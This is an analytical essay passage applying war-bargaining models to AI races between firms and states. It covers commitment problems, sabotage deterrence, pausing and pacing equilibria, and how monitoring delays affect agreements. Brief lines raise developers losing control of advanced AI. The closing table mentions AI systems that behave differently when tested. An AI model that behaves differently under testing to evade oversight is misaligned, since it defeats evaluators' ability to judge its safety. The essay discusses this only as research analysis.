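B can hand over all of this year's prize, but that is worth only 1, so the rest has to come next year. Suppose that by then A's chance of winning has fallen to 10% and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A could then expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a fight, so B would have no reason to give it anything, whatever B had promised. B can therefore credibly offer at most 1 in total, and A fights this year.

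If A's chance falls only to 50%, A could expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting next year, and B would have to give it that much to avoid a fight. B's best credible offer is then 1.4, so A settles. A is indifferent if its chance falls to 30%, and fights if it falls further.

These figures assume that B can make a final offer next year that leaves A no better off than if it fought. Powell's own calculation allows A more, because it limits B's promises only by what B could get by fighting. When A's chance is 10%, B could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting next year, which leaves up to 0.2 for A. A's total could then reach 1.2, which would make it indifferent between fighting and settling. If A's chance fell to 5%, it would fight on either calculation.

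In general, Powell found that a settlement fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. For two very patient states that face a single, permanent shift, the condition is

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of victory and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 10%, about 11 points will do.

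Powell traced two other kinds of war to the same cause. One is war caused by a first-strike advantage. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival that advantage, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. In the other, states bargain over a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights before the Six-Day War of 1967. Each concession weakens the side that makes it and leads to further demands. War doesn't follow if each concession shifts power only slightly, but conceding a mountain pass might shift it abruptly. Advanced chips could have a similar effect in an AI race, because a country that obtained them in one deal would be stronger when it negotiated the next.

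Politics inside a country can also create a commitment problem. Suppose the faction in power controls 90% of a state's resources and its domestic opponents get 10%. The state has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the prize. If the faction has a 50% chance of staying in power after a peace deal, but at least a 62% chance after a victory, no division of the prize satisfies both it and the enemy. The faction would accept a smaller total to get a larger share of it, because its domestic opponents can't credibly promise to compensate it for keeping the peace.

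Sometimes the obstacle is the cost of deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about keeping enough forces ready to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but feared that the expense would drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country had a duty to start a war at the most favorable moment.

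### Why learning may not end the contest

In *Information, Commitment, and War*, Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011) combined shifting power with private information and found that what a side learns by fighting can prolong a war. In the two-year example, suppose A doesn't know whether B is growing quickly, which would cut A's chance to 10%, or slowly, which would cut it to 50%. If A thinks the two are equally likely, waiting is worth at most 1.2 on average, the same as fighting. If A then learns that B is growing quickly, it will fight.

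Wolford and colleagues also found that these wars can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last. Ramsay saw a similar decline in twentieth-century wars, but attributed it to bluffing states quitting early. A side may also expand its war aims as it becomes more certain that its opponent will one day be unacceptably strong.

Even so, many wars end in a deal. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) reports that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. If mistrust caused some of these wars, the fighting must somehow have made a promise believable.

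Leventoğlu and Slantchev suggest that it did so through destruction. In their model neither side hides anything, but either can break a peace deal with a surprise attack. Their main example has a prize worth 12 and two sides with resources of 30 each, which makes 72 in all. In every battle, each side loses 1 and there is an 18% chance that one of them collapses. If both fight, they share this risk equally, but if one attacks by surprise, its victim bears all of it. If one side collapses, the other takes everything that is left.

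The two sides fight 12 battles and then make peace if both have survived. By then only 48 is left. If they split it equally, each side gets 24, which is less than the 30 it could have kept by giving up the prize at the start. Most of these wars would end before the settlement, since the chance that both sides survive 12 battles is 0.82¹², or about 9%.

They can't settle one battle sooner because each knows that peace is close. With 50 left, an equal split would give each side 25. But a surprise attack would be worth

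0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24 = 28.3

because the attacker would either win everything or make peace at the next opportunity. After the twelfth battle, an attack is worth slightly less than the 24 that each side gets from peace. The next chance to settle would come only after seven more battles, and that prospect is just bad enough to deter both. Each side would be safer if it could threaten a long war in response to an attack, but neither would carry out the threat if it could settle sooner.

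In these models, fighting solves the trust problem by reducing what a surprise attack could win. An AI race could instead make the problem worse. If each advance makes the prize larger, the temptation to break a deal will grow as the race goes on.

Fear of a broken promise can also keep the two sides from making any serious offers. After January 1943 the Allies demanded Germany's unconditional surrender. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, argues that they did so largely because they did not believe they could enforce a deal with Hitler. But some long wars end in a settlement, apparently because the two sides learned something by fighting, and Fearon noted that mistrust alone can't explain these wars.

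Fearon therefore modeled a government that doesn't know whether a rebel group is weak or too strong to defeat, and that can't credibly promise to keep its terms. If a weak group accepts a modest offer, it reveals its weakness, and the government will offer less next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A weak group would accept only if the first payment were large enough to make up for the poor terms afterwards. But a strong group would take that payment too, and then go back to war.

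When the government can revise its terms quickly, no offer will separate weak rebels from strong ones. The government makes offers it expects both types to refuse, and fights to see whether the rebels survive. If they last long enough, it concludes they are probably strong and offers terms that both types accept. Their acceptance then reveals nothing about their strength, so the government has no new reason to cut the offer.

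For example, suppose the country yields 1 a year in peacetime, while in war the government gets 0.5 a year and the rebels get 0.3. The discount rate is 5%, and a weak group would last two years on average. In Fearon's model, the government settles once it puts the chance that the rebels are weak below

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.3) = 6.7%

where 0.2 is what fighting wastes each year and the 0.5 in the denominator is the yearly rate at which a weak group would be defeated. If the government starts at 50%, the war can last 5.3 years without a serious offer from it.

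A slow rival in the invented AI race had the same reason to distrust the leader's offer. If a developer agreed to slow down in return for very little, its competitors might soon ask for more.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

In a race between states, a country that expects to fall behind is in the position of the declining state. If its rival could gain a decisive advantage, the country could lose almost all of its ability to defend itself, so it might attack before the rival's system was ready.

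Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this danger could serve as a deterrent. They expected states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate them through AI, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expects its own bid for dominance to fail, none has to trust the others' promises.

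In the two-year example, A would not need to fight now if sabotage could keep its chance of winning next year above 30%. But A would have to discover B's project in time and damage it enough. B would also have to see the sabotage as a limited act rather than the start of a war.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think such a project would probably be too large to hide. They are less confident that a conflict would stay limited. A rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to contain the war that followed. It might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity.

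They use this danger to argue that racing defeats its own purpose. People who favor a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. But a government that believed this would see an American project as a threat to its existence. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, which contradicts the case for racing; did not know about the project, which is unlikely; or thought they could still win, which requires a close race that the United States might lose.

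Katzke and Futerman add that advocates of a race have given China and Russia clear reasons to worry. They cite Amodei's hope that democracies would gain "robust military superiority" and turn it into an "eternal 1991".

Even a country that won the AI race might regret it. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the country that built it if its developers lost control of it. If they kept control, they might have more power than a democracy could check.

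Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone is worth 3, racing together is worth 2, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5 instead, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

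The argument is persuasive only if governments accept that winning alone would be worse than mutual restraint. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has acted as if it believed this. Even if both believed it, each would want proof that the other was holding back, and inspectors might not be able to provide it.

### Whether a leader can promise restraint

In a 2025 article, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of earning trust. They ask how the United States could show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival.

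In their game, state A is about to gain a decisive advantage. It is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first sends a signal, such as a promise it would lose a lot by breaking. B then either attacks, in which case each side loses c, or waits. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to trample B. An aggressive A would gain V by trampling B, and a restrained A would gain nothing. Either way, B would lose L, which is more than c. If A doesn't trample B, both sides get zero.

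Suppose c is 2, V is 10 and L is 20. Without a signal, B attacks if it thinks the chance that A will trample it is more than 2/20, or 10%. The table shows how the four kinds of signal that Patell and Guest consider would work with these numbers.

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if A tramples B | A public promise that A can't break without harming its reputation | Deters an aggressive A if the penalty is at least 10 |
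| Sunk cost | At once, whatever A does later | The immediate expense of mobilizing troops | Doesn't show which type A is |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever A does | The upkeep of a military base abroad | Doesn't show which type A is |
| Reducible cost | At once, but A recovers the money if it shows restraint | A deposit with a third party | Deters an aggressive A if the deposit is at least 10 |

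A can't prove its good intentions by spending money that it will lose whatever it does later. An aggressive A gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would pay at least as much to look harmless. But with a large enough penalty or deposit, which both types of A accept, neither type has a reason to trample B, so B doesn't need to know which type it faces.

For a promise to reveal A's type, an aggressive A must also think it worse to leave its advantage unused than to fight early, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. If it puts the loss from leaving the advantage unused at 3 and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 12, it will refuse to make the promise and will accept an early war.

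A's leaders, or their aims, may also change. Under Patell and Guest's formula, with the same numbers, B attacks despite A's promise if B sees more than a 10% chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive. This makes sense only if A's leaders would then value domination at more than the penalty, since otherwise the penalty would still deter them.

It is hard to see where a large enough penalty would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments would have little power to punish a country with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country as a deposit and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. But the United States might take them back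 by force, and even a deposit that is enormous by today's standards could seem trivial after AI had made the country far richer.

Their other suggestions range from modest to speculative. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave, and Congress could take more control over decisions to strike first. Engineers might design weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or a mechanism that disables important American assets if the United States strikes first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest think any one of the modest measures would probably be too weak, but several together might be enough.

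They are more optimistic when the adversary is uncertain. B may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get one, or that A would use it to trample B. If B puts the chances of these at 50%, 60% and 40%, the overall risk is 12%, and B attacks. If A's measures reduce the last figure to 30%, the risk falls to 9%, and B waits. A may therefore be able to prevent an attack by making itself only somewhat less threatening. The advantage might also be temporary, in which case A's promise would only have to hold until B caught up.

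In this example, better information could cause a war. If B learned for certain that a decisive advantage was possible, the risk would double from 9% to 18%, and B would attack.

### Whether AI will shift power fast enough

The main reply to the third view is that AI may not change the balance of power suddenly enough. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improved military capabilities gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. If AI spread through the economy as Industrial Revolution technologies did, the leading developer would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. In the published version of *The Armed Peace* (2007), Leventoğlu and Slantchev likewise explain that when states can renegotiate while power is shifting, the rising state can extract small concessions one at a time without war.

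A slow decline can still lead to a fight. In a three-year version of the earlier example, each year's prize is worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 for every prize still undivided. If A's chance of winning falls evenly from 70% to 40% to 10%, fighting in the first year is worth 3 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.8 to A. If A waits, it can expect at most 1 from the first year's prize and 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the other two, or 1.6 in total, so it fights. If its chance is still 55% in the second year, waiting is worth up to 1.9, and A settles. With more years at stake, a smaller early shift is enough to start a war, because the winner keeps more.

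The estimated American lead of about six months suggests that rivals have so far stayed fairly close. This is some evidence for the gradual view, but it would count for less if AI began to improve itself rapidly, as Aschenbrenner expected. Rivals' beliefs also matter. Patell and Guest have doubts about a decisive advantage, but they think fear of one could lead to war. They note that specialists disagree widely about how likely this is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are among those who think it most likely, while Burdette and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

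Firms in the same country may find it easier to rely on each other's promises, because courts can enforce their contracts. Powell compares a peaceful settlement to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit but works only if the loser can't refuse the result. American and Chinese developers have no court that could reliably hold both to a deal, and even within one country, a court might not uphold an agreement between competitors to slow down.

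## Fourth view: the rivals share a danger, and each waits for the other to stop

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause in building bigger AI models if every other major company agreed to one. "I think so," Hassabis replied. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world accepted some minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who remarked that this was easy to say because nobody expected all the others to agree soon.

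On another panel, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too. The moderator suggested that he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei answered that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it would be hard to reach "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down." If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out.

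On the fourth view, the main loss from a race is a disaster that would harm all the racers, and their problem is how to stop together. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the two executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but Hassabis said he would stop if the others did, which is closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

A shared hazard makes it easier to find a division that both sides prefer to racing. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and the only downside of racing is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and inflicts a further loss of 1 on each side. Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28 to A and 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.12 to B. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.28 and 0.88, as long as both sides really stop.

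### How far two firms go when each can see the other

*Racing to Ruin* begins with the Davos remarks, although it presents Amodei's comment on a slower pace as an answer to the question about a pause. In its model, two firms develop AI at the same fixed speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm. Only development creates the risk, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep earning money from what they have built.

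If a firm's rival has already stopped, continuing for another moment raises the firm's future profits by some percentage but runs some risk of losing them all. The firm stops when the hazard rate is as high as the growth rate of those profits.

This rule gives an upper bound on how far the technology goes. Suppose the two firms are level and have reached the point where either would stop if the other did. If one stops, it knows the other will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The last firm to stop always goes at least that far because, under the model's assumptions, a more advanced rival makes further progress more valuable.

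In one of the paper's examples, progress makes the market larger and also wins customers from the other firm. The market grows at a rate of 0.3, and a firm that is level with its rival gains another 0.5 by pulling ahead. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The upper bound is therefore

(1/0.4) × ln[(0.3 + 0.5)/0.2] = 3.5

The table compares this with the lower bound and with the point where the two firms would stop if they could decide together. The same numbers give the chances of disaster.

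| Stopping point | Technology level | Hazard at that level | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

Both firms would be better off if they both stopped at 1.0, but they can't. If one did, the other could raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 by going on alone, while facing a hazard of only 0.3. This part of the race is much like a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis's answer fits only from 3.5 onward, when each firm would stop if the other did. By then the firms would keep a promise to stop without outside enforcement, once each believed the other, but they have already taken most of the risk. With these numbers, there is an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm could improve on by changing its own) in which both go to the upper bound.

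A higher hazard makes the firms stop earlier in this model, but only because the danger ends when development does. If the most advanced system remained dangerous after both firms had stopped, each would compare the growth rate of its profits with

λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast it is rising and r is the discount rate. Suppose r and λ′ are both 0.1 and progress raises profits at a rate of 0.3. If λ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.5 and the firm stops. If λ is 0.5, the fraction is only 0.17 and the firm carries on. Firms that already expect a disaster have little left to lose, so a little more danger hardly matters to them.

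### When a stop takes time to notice

These bounds hold only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. *Racing to Ruin* then supposes that the news arrives after a random delay. In its main example, the hazard is constant at 1, or a 63% chance of disaster within a year if time is measured in years. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 10%.

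If both firms stop at once, each gets 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18 times. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74 times. The table shows what happens if one firm stops first and the other keeps racing until it notices.

| Average delay before the rival notices | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |
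| 2 years | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |

If the rival takes more than 15 years on average to respond, stopping first is worse than racing forever, so both firms may race until disaster strikes. The limit is this long because racing is so dangerous in the example. If the hazard were lower, the firms would be less willing to wait.

With shorter delays, each firm would rather stop first than race forever, but would prefer that its rival stop first. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer while they wait and the more patient one wins. The biologist John Maynard Smith developed the standard model in 1974.

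Faster news shortens the wait because it reduces the benefit of going second. If news takes a month to arrive on average, the second firm to stop gets only about 0.5 more than the first, while each loses about 0.6 from another month of racing, so neither has much reason to hold out. In general, how far firms go past the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, provided the delay is short enough.

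### Whether the other side would ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop under the right conditions. Amodei's remarks about geopolitical adversaries suggest that he had no such confidence in China. *Racing to Ruin* models this kind of distrust with two types of firm, one that weighs profits against danger and one that never stops. Each firm knows only its own type.

Suppose the two firms have agreed to stop on the same day, and news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. A firm could break the agreement by racing on until it saw that its rival had stopped. If the rival was willing to stop, waiting to check would reduce the firm's payoff from 10 to 5.45. If the rival was the type that never stops, the firm would get 1.18 by racing on, instead of 0.74. It therefore keeps the agreement if

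odds that the rival is willing × (10 − 5.45) ≥ 1.18 − 0.74

This requires odds of about 0.096, or an 8.8% chance, that the rival is willing. Stopping first, without an agreed date, is worthwhile if that chance is at least 17.4%. The threshold is higher because the firm has to wait for the news to reach its rival.

These two figures divide the possibilities into three zones:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
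|---|---|
| Below 8.8% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 8.8% to 17.4% | Willing firms may stop at once, or may never stop |
| Above 17.4% | Willing firms can stop at once, and are less likely to race forever as trust increases |

If each firm puts the chance at 50%, two willing firms have at most a 4% chance of racing forever. Firms can cooperate at such low levels of trust because the hazard is extreme. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the formulas would give a single boundary at 38%, with no middle zone.

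Better monitoring can make things worse at first. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If a firm takes more than about 2.3 years on average to detect that its rival has stopped, the two can still agree to stop on the same day, because waiting to check would mean years of extra danger. If the delay falls to a year, waiting adds little enough danger that each firm prefers to see proof first. But if both wait, neither stops, and they race until disaster. Once the delay is below about seven months, a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow soon enough.

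With these numbers, the reversal happens only when the chance that the rival is willing lies between about 7% and 12%, so it is not a general argument against monitoring. But it suggests that deeply suspicious rivals might agree to stop together and then lose the agreement because they got slightly better at checking on each other. If the chance is below about 4.7%, even instant news would not help.

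### Slowing down instead of stopping

Few people in the industry propose stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would choose pacing instead, as Amodei proposed. A firm's development speed is 1 at full speed and 0 when paused. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a hazard until the threshold catches up, even if development has paused.

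Firms that pace themselves race up to the threshold and then advance at speed g. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they keep racing, because by waiting they would lose too much growth and remain in danger for too long. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before the technology gets far above the threshold.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each develops faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by

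(1 − g)(α − β)

If the hazard is below this figure, both prefer racing to pacing, so no agreement to pace can last. A firm that already expects its rival to race makes a different comparison. Its rival's progress will hurt it whatever it does, so it considers only what its own extra speed would bring:

(1 − g)α

Up to this level of hazard, racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. Above it, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while, even though its rival won't.

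Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, in which the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard rises with the distance above the safety threshold. To compare it with the cutoffs, they calculate an effective hazard of 0.9, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

| Effective hazard | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
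| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

At 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing 0.345, measured against its initial rate of profit. Both would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Suppose one firm is on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. Slowing down until its rival catches up is better than racing only if the rival then paces too. The leader gets about 0.370 if both pace after that, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing, which is slightly less than the 0.345 it would have had by racing from the start.

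Faster safety research can remove this uncertainty. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, leaving pacing as the only equilibrium. If g were 0.05, the lower cutoff would be 0.95, leaving only racing. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racers then stay close to the threshold for a long time, so racing does them little harm.

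A firm that is only pacing can threaten to speed up again, which a firm that has stopped for good can't do. Both firms can pace as long as neither has raced, and race forever once either has. When the hazard is never above the upper cutoff, this arrangement works whenever both prefer joint pacing to joint racing. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

A threat to resume racing can also protect the weaker side in a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a leader that shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which in return doesn't pursue the most dangerous technology. If the leader offered yearly payments instead, it could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to race, so the laggard would refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader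 breaks its word. When the stakes are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The bargain can still hold when monitoring is imperfect.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

A threat to speed up deters a rival only if the rival's progress becomes visible in time. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, during which a firm has a new capability that its rival can't yet see. In this version, an AI model earns profits and creates danger only after deployment. A firm that races secretly can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and keep the benefit afterward.

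Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at every level above the safety threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, if the lag is L, secretly racing against a firm that paces is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

This comes to 0.377 if the lag is 0.25, 0.395 if it is 0.5 and 0.410 if it is 1. Pacing is worth 0.400, so pacing lasts only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61. The unit of time is arbitrary, but with a lag of that length, before its rival reacted, a cheating firm could raise its profits to 84% above what pacing would earn.

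The longest lag at which pacing can continue depends heavily on the hazard. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09, which would let a cheating firm gain about 9% before discovery. Below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag. At 1.0 or above, pacing can continue with a lag of any length, because a firm would rather pace even if it could race undetected.

A shorter lag always helps in this model, whereas faster news can do harm in *Racing to Ruin*. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms already know that both are willing to pace, so they use monitoring to catch cheating, not to decide whether to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing outside evaluators inside each firm to track its unreleased models.

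### What rivals learn in a war and in a shared danger

In most of the war models, at least one side is unsure who is stronger or how much the other minds fighting, and it gradually finds out from battles and refused offers. Here the hazard and both firms' profits are known from the start. Each firm can learn only whether the other has stopped or can be trusted to stop.

In Slantchev's model, two sides that agree on the odds can settle at once. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms may agree on every number in the race and still continue until disaster, because each expects the other to continue. Racing longer doesn't help them converge on anything.

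It may even reduce their trust. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be willing to stop or never to stop, and that a willing rival would have a 40% chance of visibly stopping within a year. After a year with no sign of a stop, the firm will put the chance that its rival is willing at

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

In Powell's model of war, a rival that survives another round also looks tougher, and the other side responds with a better offer. But a firm that becomes more suspicious of its rival has less reason to offer to stop.

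War also allows more learning than a race in which the rivals share a danger. Two armies can fight several battles and still have most of the prize left to divide. If each round of a race carries a 20% chance of disaster, the racers have only about an even chance of surviving three rounds to use what they have learned.

### When nobody knows how dangerous the technology is

Nobody knows the hazard for advanced AI, so the hardest assumption to accept is that both firms know it. In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb, and Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, recount that some worry remained until the first test in July 1945, although Teller's calculations turned out to be wrong. The United States went ahead partly because it feared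 a German bomb. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so this fear better explains why the project began than why it didn't pause at the end.

Stafford and colleagues model two states that learn about a dangerous technology as time passes. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. If it deploys, it can choose a more powerful version or a safer one. The first to succeed gains a decisive advantage, but a disaster harms both. Progress is partly random, so the state that is behind may catch up.

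By waiting, the states in this model learn how to make the technology safer, whereas the sides in a war learn by fighting. A pause would therefore give the rivals the information they lack. Whether waiting is too risky depends mainly on how hostile they are to each other. Stafford and colleagues think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, but Russia might.

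The most dangerous rival is a hostile state that is somewhat behind. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it takes risks, and one that has caught up can compete without taking them. A state in between can win only by skimping on safety, and the leader may then do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a publicly known close race was the most dangerous kind, but in their model a state can't wait to learn more before it deploys. An American lead of around six months could put China in the dangerous middle position if the Chinese government sees an American victory as a catastrophe.

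Safety research can also backfire in this model. If it makes a powerful version of the technology somewhat safer, a state that would have used a weaker version may decide to use the powerful one, and the total risk can rise. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they would have taken the risk anyway.

Rivals might also learn about the hazard by racing. Suppose the chance of disaster in each half-year of racing is either 2% or 20%, and both firms think the two are equally likely, so their average estimate is 11%. After four half-years without a disaster, the probability they give the higher figure falls to 31%, and their average estimate falls to 7.5%. If they are willing to race whenever they estimate the risk at below 9%, they would have agreed at the beginning to stop, but now they want to continue. Each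 half-year without a disaster makes them more confident that racing is safe, even if the true figure is 20%. A visible accident or near miss could raise their estimate again.

The firms may also disagree about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, suppose one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The first would like both to pace, but the second thinks racing is better for everyone. To the first firm, the second looks like a rival that never stops, although evidence might change the second firm's mind.

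A warning from the first firm would carry little weight, like Russia's in July 1914, because that firm would benefit if its rival slowed down, whether or not the technology was dangerous. Slowing down first would make the warning more credible, but the firm would lose ground if its rival remained unconvinced.

### Whether a pause could be in each country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a disaster has to be before a state would pause for selfish reasons. In their model, two states compete to develop superintelligence, and each chooses whether to race or to pause and make its work fully safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. Winning safely is worth 1, and a loss of control costs both states C. In the most hostile version, losing to a rival that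 keeps control is worth 0.

Between two equal states, each can expect 0.5 if both pause. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82% when a small advantage matters a great deal. It can then expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, so each state will pause if it expects the other to. But a state will pause while its rival races only if C is above 8.9. The table applies the same formulas to unequal states.

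| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The middle band for equal states resembles the range in which Fudenberg and Koh's firms may either race or pace. A strong leader has less need to race, so it may pause at a lower value of C. The laggard may take advantage of this unless it also fears a disaster enough not to. If the loser kept 30% of the benefits of a safe victory, the two cutoffs for equal states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9, so an agreement to share the benefits would also make stopping easier.

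These values of C are not very high. A government that thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning safely was good would pause in every row of the table. Yet neither the United States nor China has paused. Either they don't think losing control would be that bad, or they think it is much less likely than 15%. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

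Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, polls showing public concern, and the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. Much of this evidence is about researchers and the public, and government policy has not moved steadily one way. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, which Roussel and colleagues count as a sign of growing concern, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 are better evidence that both governments now see a danger, but they don't show how serious either government thinks it is.

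The model also uses the same value of C for both states. Suppose instead that the United States put C at 10 and China put it at 1. If the two were evenly matched, the United States would pause whatever China did, and China would race.

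## What an AI race reveals, and to whom

In costly-process models, fighting brings the two sides' estimates together because both can see the result of every battle, such as the loss of a city. An AI race can do the same only if the rivals can see its results and understand what those results indicate.

A race could reveal who is ahead, what the prize is worth or how dangerous the technology is. The table shows how rivals might learn each of these.

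| | Events that carry the information | Who sees them | Who can distort them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead | Model releases and test results | Everyone, if the model is public; otherwise only its developer | Developers, by hiding models, choosing flattering tests or copying a rival |
| What the prize is worth | Sales, productivity gains, scientific and military uses | Mostly everyone, but slowly | Firms that want investment and officials who want budgets |
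| How dangerous the technology is | Accidents, near misses and safety tests | The developer first, and others if it tells them or if they are harmed | Developers, and AI systems that behave differently when tested |

### What rivals could learn from DeepSeek R1

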